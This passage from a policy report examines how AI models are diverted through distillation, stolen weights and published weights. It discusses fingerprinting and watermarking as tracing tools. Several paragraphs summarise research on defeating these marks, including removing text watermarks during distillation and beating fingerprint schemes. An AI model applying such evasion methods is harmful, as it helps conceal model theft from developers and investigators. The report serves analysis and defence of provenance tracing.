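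At least one part of the advisory can't be right as written. It says that the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 included GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have had later DeepSeek models in mind, or combined two periods. The mistake doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models contributed to which of DeepSeek's.

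The agencies also call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy, which the published numbers neither establish nor rule out. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges would contain about 150 billion tokens, or about 1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using for the initial training of V3. Distillation on this scale could not replace initial training, but it could matter much more in the later stages, when developers use far less data to teach a model to reason or write software. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on the practice.

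Whether distillation is diversion depends on the definition. The distiller breaks the developer's terms of use, but those are a contract, and diversion as described in the UNIDIR brief requires a breach of national or international law. Opening thousands of accounts under false names may well be fraud in some countries. If a company distilled a model through an honestly registered account, it would be harder to identify which law it had broken.

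The agencies recommend that developers share information with one another and watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, which would make the stolen training material less valuable. Honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse service, and might never find out why.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

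Account logs can show who queried a model, but not which model's answers were used to train another. Output that identifies a model as Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence of distillation, because the web is full of text generated by both. Researchers have therefore tried to put marks in models that can still be detected after copying and further training.

A fingerprint is a secret question that the developer has trained the model to answer in an unusual way. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it is probably a copy. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of matching each answer, and the questions were independent, its chance of matching at least five out of ten would be about 1 in 40 million. The developer could therefore still identify a stolen model after the thief had erased half of its fingerprints.

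In 2025 Anshul Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into a Llama model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably worse. The fingerprints persisted after standard further training. Later that year Nasery and colleagues tested ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes against attackers, who defeated all ten while keeping the models useful. Fingerprints therefore seem to work well for identifying careless copiers but poorly for those who know what to look for.

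Giving every recipient a differently marked copy would restore something like a serial number. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online under another name. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy. He did not explain what part the watermark played in finding the source. If each of five cloud companies has its own mark, a leaked copy can in principle be traced to one of them. However, two companies might be able to find and remove the differences by comparing their copies.

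Marks in the weights don't help against distillation, because the distiller never has the weights. To trace distillation, the developer has to mark the text the model produces. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" at each step, and the model slightly favours green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone who has the rule can detect the mark by counting the green tokens.

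If half of all tokens are green by chance, an ordinary passage of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. A passage with 560 is 3.8 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in 14,000 passages. Longer texts give stronger evidence. A 4,000-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens would be 7.6 standard deviations above the average.

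A model trained on watermarked text can pick up the same slight preference. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues showed that they could detect this in a model whose weights were available, even when only 5% of its training text carried the watermark. The probability of such a result by chance was below 1 in 100,000. That is strong evidence when testing a single suspected model, but the test is less suitable for a general search. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of 2 million models would wrongly flag about 20.

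Distillers can also remove this mark. In 2025 Leyi Pan and colleagues tested ways of learning from a watermarked model without inheriting the watermark. Rewriting the training text to target the watermark eliminated it, and so did correcting for it when the finished model produced its answers. The second method took little computation and preserved what the new model had learned. The developer also has to apply the watermark before anyone takes the outputs, so it cannot help investigate older campaigns that used unmarked text.

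Investigators can more easily tell whether one model was copied from another if they have the weights of both. Models trained separately have unrelated weights, while a lightly modified copy stays close to the original. Comparing weights helps with published models, but not with a commercial product that runs on its owner's servers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, warns that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that the results are far harder to find than a piece of equipment.

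### The framework adapted to rented chips and models

The DAF's four elements still apply to several of these routes, although some need new categories.

| Route | Enabling factors and actors | Point of diversion | Method | Fit with the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Front companies; cloud operators | Data centre | Rental to a barred user | Carries over where the law requires a licence |
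| Stolen weights | Weak security; hackers, staff, licensed partners | Developer's or partner's servers | Copying | Actors and point carry over; needs a method in which nothing goes missing |
| Resold accounts | False identities; proxy operators | An account in use | Resale or sharing of access | Mostly carries over |
| Distillation | False identities; rival developers | The developer's public service | Training on outputs | Needs a new point and a new method |
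| Published weights with a restrictive licence | No technical control after release; any user | After download | Forbidden use | Needs a method for a change of use |
| Published weights with an unrestricted licence | None needed | None | None | "Unauthorised" has no meaning under the licence |

Of the methods used to divert shipped goods, deception carries over most directly to online services. A false name on a Claude account hides the real user, just as a false name on an order for servers hides the real buyer. An investigator can look for the same signs in both cases, such as a payment from somebody with no visible connection to the customer.

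The framework has no method for a change of use. This is already a gap for rifles and components, but it is much more serious for models. The researchers behind ChatBIT did not need to steal anything or deceive anybody to get Llama. If their use was unauthorised, it was only because of what they did with the model afterwards. To record this, a coder would need a method that covers an authorised download followed by a forbidden use, and none of the framework's 25 methods does.

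Under an unrestricted licence, no user is unauthorised. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell it. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If DeepSeek had published that model on the same terms, the attacker was authorised to use it despite committing a crime, so tracing the model to its last lawful holder would lead to the attacker.
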